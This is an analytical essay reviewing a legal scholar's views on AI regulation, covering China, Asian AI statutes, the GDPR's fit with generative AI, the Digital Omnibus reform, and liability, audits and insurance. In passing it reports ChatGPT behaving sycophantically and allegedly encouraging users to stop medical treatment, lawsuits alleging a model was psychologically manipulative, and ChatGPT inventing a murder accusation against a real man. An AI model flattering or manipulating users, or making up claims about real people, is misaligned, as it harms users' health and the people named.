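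Only the pressure from parents counts against the command-and-control label. When the chatbot DeepSeek refuses to criticize Xi Jinping's government, its developer is obeying the state without waiting for an order. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* reports that the system has been described as "highly reactive" and "adaptive", which fits better. The state decides which content is forbidden and lets companies help work out how to block it. G'sell's label therefore still fits on political content, but China looks more like the EU on technical detail than her continuum implies.

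G'sell also told Renaissance Numérique that the Chinese are "the only ones" genuinely concerned about addiction, and that Americans completely reject such rules. This is wrong as stated, although China's 2023 measures do require providers to keep minors from becoming addicted to generative AI. California and New York both passed laws against addictive social media feeds for children in 2024. In October 2025, California added a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. The EU has used the Digital Services Act against addictive design at TikTok. G'sell was more accurate in 2024, when she wrote that Chinese legislators were "among the few" to address the problem.

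### The rest of Asia and the fading Brussels effect

G'sell liked the approach to AI regulation she found on a trip to Asia in late 2025. She told Renaissance Numérique that regulators there were "far more pragmatic" than Europeans and much more concerned about risks than Americans. She said Japan, South Korea and Taiwan concentrate on how people use AI because they expect to build applications on other countries' models, often open Chinese ones. Her account oversimplifies South Korea's position, since its government chose five teams in 2025 to develop the country's own foundation models.

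She also said South Korea was the only one of these countries with "a real law", though a very basic one. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It sets duties for high-impact systems, requires labels on generated content and caps fines at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

Her claim holds only if a "real law" must impose penalties and the comparison covers only Japan and Taiwan. In May 2025, Japan passed an AI law that promotes the technology and contains no fines. Taiwan, which she described as still drafting a law, passed its basic AI law in December 2025. Vietnam adopted a broader, risk-based law the same month. By the time the interview appeared in English, South Korea was one of several Asian countries with an AI statute.

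G'sell's view of Europe's influence has changed more. In 2024 she expected the AI Act to set global standards, as the GDPR had done for privacy, because companies would find it impractical to build separate models for different markets. She also pointed to Brazil, where lawmakers were working on a bill with similar risk tiers. In the later interview she said the AI Act would not have this "Brussels effect", and blamed both Trump's campaign against European rules and Europe's own retreat.

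Some critics never expected other governments to copy the Act. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano argue in *Empires of Exceptionalism* that it reflects needs peculiar to the EU and doesn't suit other jurisdictions. California's SB 53 is some evidence for their view. The privacy lawyer Haley Fine writes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that the state has "once again followed suit" after Europe, but she sees few other similarities between the two laws.

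The Brussels effect occurs when governments copy European law, but also when companies adopt EU rules on their own because they want to sell in Europe. G'sell may be giving up on this second form too early. The regulatory news service MLex describes AI companies as caught in a "sandwich" between California, where most of the leading ones are based, and a European market too profitable to abandon. A developer that has tested a model for the Commission has little reason not to use the results when it releases the same model elsewhere.

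But it can keep the model out of Europe. G'sell noted in her 2024 draft that Meta would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model in the EU because it found the rules unpredictable. This was already a reason to doubt her forecast, since Meta could avoid building a separate European model by not releasing one there at all.

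## Why does G'sell think broad technology laws go out of date, and what does she propose?

In 2024 G'sell expected the AI Act to spread around the world as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had. A year later, in *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation* (2025), she treated the GDPR as a warning. She argues that a broad law based on general principles can, within a few years, fit the technology it governs so poorly that some of its rules become hard or impossible to apply. She calls this statutory obsolescence.

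Napoleon's Civil Code of 1804 became outdated as France industrialized, and French jurists responded by asking judges to interpret it more freely. G'sell doubts that freer interpretation is enough for technology laws today, because the technology changes almost weekly and judges may not understand it.

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, before foundation models existed. The law covers personal data, meaning any information that identifies a living person directly or indirectly. This data can appear in a model's training material, users' prompts and the model's answers. G'sell thinks three of the law's requirements fit generative AI badly: a lawful basis for using the data, accuracy and erasure.

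### Consent, legitimate interest and accuracy

A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, and only two are realistic for training a model. One is consent, which G'sell considers virtually impossible to get for text scraped from the web, because the developer would have to ask millions of strangers. People must also consent to each specific purpose, and nobody knows in advance what a general-purpose model will be used for. A company can ask its own users when they sign up, but their consent covers only what they type into the service.

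The other basis is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without people's consent if it has a good enough reason and their rights don't outweigh it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta couldn't rely on this basis to track users for targeted advertising, which raised doubts about whether companies could use it for AI training. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted legitimate interest as a basis for AI in December 2024, subject to a three-part test.

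A company that wants to train a chatbot must identify a legitimate aim, such as assisting users. It must then show that it couldn't reasonably achieve that aim with less personal data or none, and that the rights of the people in the data don't override its interest. Meta soon announced that it would train its models on public posts by adults in the EU, a plan it had suspended in June 2024 after the Irish regulator objected. Privacy groups immediately attacked the decision, so the Board's opinion hadn't settled much.

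The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase errors. G'sell describes two complaints about ChatGPT. In one, the chatbot kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could fix this only by blocking all personal data about him, and that doing so would unjustifiably restrict freedom of expression. In the other, a complaint in Norway, ChatGPT allegedly accused a man of murdering two of his children and trying to kill the third.

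G'sell concludes that compliance "appears unattainable", because developers can neither prevent every false statement nor systematically correct them afterward. This goes too far, because the law requires reasonable steps and OpenAI itself named one it could take. Whether blocking a public figure's data is reasonable is debatable, but the case for blocking a false murder accusation against a private person is much stronger.

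The Board has been less absolute. In a May 2024 report, it distinguished the data that goes into a model from the model's output, and noted that ChatGPT isn't necessarily trained to provide accurate facts. It still applied the accuracy principle and told providers to warn users that answers may be biased or made up. G'sell points out that most providers already give such warnings, and that nobody knows how far a warning excuses a false answer.

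### A deletion request after training

Her strongest example is the erasure of personal data. A company might scrape a woman's old forum posts and train a model on them, and she might then ask it to delete her data. The company can remove the posts from its stored training set if it can find them, but it is harder to say whether the finished model also contains her data.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a model's parameters are numbers that don't meaningfully correspond to information about identifiable people. On that view, a person's request about their data can't apply to the model itself, although it may still matter if the model's answers mention them.

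The Board took a different view that December, saying that a model can contain personal data and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is a negligible risk of someone extracting personal data from it and of it revealing such data in reply to a query, even by accident. Researchers have shown that models sometimes memorize and repeat parts of their training data, so developers can't assume their models meet this standard.

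If the model fails the test, the company can discard it and train a new one without her posts, which is a drastic response to one request. Or it can try machine unlearning, a set of techniques meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Both require the company to first find everything about her, including what other people wrote, and G'sell says it's uncertain whether either would satisfy the GDPR.

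National authorities have acted before these questions are settled. Since 2023, Italy's authority has ordered the companion chatbot Replika to suspend its service, temporarily restricted ChatGPT and blocked DeepSeek. G'sell objects that such measures protect people in only one member state and can cut its residents and businesses off from advanced technology. But not all her examples support her argument that broad technology laws go out of date. Italy acted against Replika partly because of risks to minors, and against DeepSeek because it disclosed too little about how it collected and stored data, which a company can explain whatever technology it uses.

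### Obsolete, or just disobeyed?

A law that companies find hard to follow may be out of date, or it may be working as lawmakers intended by stopping companies from doing something profitable. G'sell's article doesn't give a test for telling the difference, but Salvador's *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (2026) proposes one after reviewing 62 works on the subject.

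He calls a rule obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions and made it less likely to have mostly desirable effects. This can happen in four ways: people stop obeying the rule, it no longer achieves its aim, the aim disappears, or the rule starts causing unexpected harm.

Disobedience can therefore be a sign that a rule is obsolete, but only if changed circumstances caused it. Salvador cites copyright law, which became harder to enforce when the internet made copying cheap. He also argues that deciding whether a rule is obsolete requires a judgment about what it should achieve, and that an obsolete rule doesn't always need replacing.

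This standard gives different results for G'sell's three examples. The erasure rule assumes that a company can find a record and delete it, which isn't true of a trained model, so the rule is partly out of date. The accuracy rule has a similar problem, since a chatbot composes an answer instead of looking it up in a file that somebody could correct. But that rule's purpose is as relevant as ever, because software can invent a crime and attribute it to a real person.

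The case on lawful basis is the weakest. Consent is impractical because developers chose to collect data from people they have no contact with. That may be a good reason to change the rule if society values the models enough, but this is a dispute about priorities that the technology doesn't settle. Developers also cause some of the legal uncertainty themselves because, as G'sell notes, they disclose little about where their training data comes from.

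### The reform that G'sell thought unlikely

G'sell wrote in September 2025 that substantive reform of the GDPR "appears unlikely in the near future". Two months later, the European Commission proposed such a reform in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new article would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first opposed the new article. They rejected it in a draft in April 2026, Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the EU's own data protection bodies had supported it on the condition that it came with safeguards, according to Agence Europe.

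By October the governments had reversed themselves and restored the clause in the Council's negotiating position, which the Council announced on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the clause would let companies process personal data for AI without consent, but people could still object, and the company would still have to weigh its interest against theirs.

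The privacy group noyb, which supported the Norwegian complaint, reads the same text very differently. In noyb's *AI*, its founder Max Schrems calls the change "a digital expropriation of Europeans" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Courts would probably have to decide whether the last part of the Board's test survives, as Cornelißen's reading implies, or becomes a formality, as noyb's does.

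The Council's text would also allow sensitive data, such as health information, to remain in training material only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. G'sell's article doesn't consider this practical compromise, which regulates a model's output when the company can't remove the data. But the rule covers only sensitive data, so it might not help the woman with the forum posts.

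None of this is law yet. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February 2027. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's version. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

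In her interview with Renaissance Numérique, G'sell listed the reform with the postponed AI Act duties as "backtracking" that worried her. This is consistent with her earlier article, since she can think the law fits badly and still dislike a particular rewrite. She complained that Europe was retreating out of fear of Trump. This suggests that she probably objects more to the motive than to amending the GDPR, though she didn't discuss the content of the proposals.

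The two positions are still in tension, because in her article she treats doubts about legitimate interest as evidence that the GDPR is failing, while the new clause is meant to resolve them. She doesn't explain how to distinguish a law that is adapting from one that is being scaled back.

### Laws that can be revised

G'sell suggests that "one-size-fits-all regulations" may have to be replaced by more concrete and adaptable standards. She sees the AI Act as a more pragmatic approach. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the Act's enforcement with help from two advisory bodies. A Scientific Panel of independent experts gives technical advice, especially on systemic risks from general-purpose models, and an Advisory Forum includes companies, academics and civil society.

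G'sell approves of these bodies cautiously. She says their effectiveness "remains uncertain" and doubts that they can solve the problem alone. The GDPR gives her good reason for doubt. Its Board already explains how to apply the law, and G'sell complains that this guidance offers limited legal certainty. The Scientific Panel may understand the technology better, but it is an advisory body and, like the Board, can't rewrite a statute.

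Reuel and Undheim (2024) offer a fuller version of the idea in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*. They want binding minimum standards that reflect current knowledge and that governments revise as they learn more, rather than laws that legislators leave unchanged for five or ten years. Their best example is the AI Act itself. Legislators could add its rules for foundation models only because they were still negotiating the Act.

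They also criticize the Act for fixing a computation threshold without a way to update it, which is wrong because the Act lets the Commission change the threshold. They concede that adaptive rules can produce uncertainty and regulatory capture. The uncertainty is a serious problem for G'sell because it is her main complaint about the GDPR, and companies that find a law unclear won't be much happier with one that may soon change.

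G'sell ends the article by asking whether legislators should keep relying on broad laws, what courts should do, and whether non-binding rules and self-regulation might work better for especially complex technologies. The last suggestion is surprising because she argued in her 2024 report that voluntary promises may be worth little without independent checks.

### Judging how a company built its model

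Her later proposals rely more on that kind of check. She told Renaissance Numérique that if American companies don't want European-style duties before release, they should expect to face liability afterward. A chatbot's answers depend on what the user types, so G'sell thinks it's very hard to call a particular answer "defective" in the legal sense. She would instead have courts look at how the company developed, tested and released the model.

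One of her examples is an update that made ChatGPT "sycophantic", meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI released it in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. G'sell said the update had encouraged people to stop medical treatment, and used the episode to argue for independent audits before release.

An audit requirement would therefore have to cover updates as well as new models, which would make it slower and more expensive. Auditors would also need to test long conversations, where flattery can do the most harm. Someone would have to decide which updates are big enough to need an audit, and G'sell doesn't say who.

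She also cited seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025, which she said were about young people who took their own lives after talking to ChatGPT. But the lawsuits concerned six adults and one teenager, and four of the seven died by suicide, according to an Associated Press report summarized by the Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

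If that is true, OpenAI already had the information it needed, and an outside audit would have helped only if the auditor could have delayed the release or the company had feared that a bad report would be used against it in court. G'sell's two proposals therefore depend on each other more than she states.

The litigation has grown a lot since then. By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most make claims against OpenAI for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

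OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from product liability. The families reply that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. The question was still open in December. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families will depend more on negligence, and the court will have to look at how the company behaved, much as G'sell proposes. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive already treats software as a product.

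A case reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* resembles G'sell's example of abandoned treatment. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the medication that was keeping her alive.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. The eight suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but also cite sycophancy and insufficient testing (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

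### Can insurers make companies accept audits?

G'sell calls liability and insurance "the crux of the matter". She suggests that an insurer could refuse to cover a model unless an independent auditor had tested it. The company would then have to accept the audit even if no law required one.

*Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes a precedent from the 2010s, when insurers became nervous about cyberattacks and helped make protections such as multi-factor authentication standard. But insurers can also decline to cover a risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box".

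G'sell knows that some insurers consider hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, uninsurable because past data doesn't predict how a model will behave. Audits might make the risk easier to price, but an insurer that refuses to cover AI at all can't demand them.

So far the evidence is thin. Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, found early signs that insurers look at a company's AI practices, such as its usage policies, access controls and staff training. These checks are much less demanding than an independent test of a model. An insurance professional told her he couldn't confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion.

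The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability for AI companies could hurt the people it is meant to protect, because they would pay for insurance twice. Many tort scholars favor strict liability because victims can rarely prove what went wrong inside an opaque system.

Suppose a chatbot's bad advice causes $10,000 in medical bills, and the patient already pays for health insurance that covers them. Under strict liability, the company also buys liability insurance for the same bills and passes the cost on to its customers. Geistfeld argues that this arrangement is worthwhile only if the gain in safety exceeds the extra cost.

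His objection is weaker against G'sell than against strict liability, because she would judge companies by their conduct. Audits would also leave records that victims can use as proof, which would help with the problem that leads other scholars to favor strict liability. The duplication is also smaller in the cases she cites, because health insurance pays for treatment but doesn't compensate parents for the death of a child.

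G'sell herself concedes the more damaging objection, that the largest developers are so rich they don't need conventional insurance. OpenAI is the defendant in all of the examples she uses to show why audits are necessary, so an insurer's refusal might have changed nothing in those cases.

Insurers might still influence the large developers indirectly. G'sell expects that smaller companies building on other firms' models, and companies deploying autonomous agents, will need insurance. If their insurers accepted only audited models, a developer that refused an audit would lose customers. But this works only if customers can switch, and a small company can't audit a closed model without the developer's help. Kai Zenner, an aide in the European Parliament, warned Riedenstein that small European firms could suffer most if insurers take the lead, because insurance may become too expensive or impossible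 to get.

G'sell told Renaissance Numérique that she was in the early stages of this research, and she doesn't appear to have published any results as of December 2026. She hasn't yet explained what an insurer's audit should test, who would pay the auditor, or how much cover a model would need.
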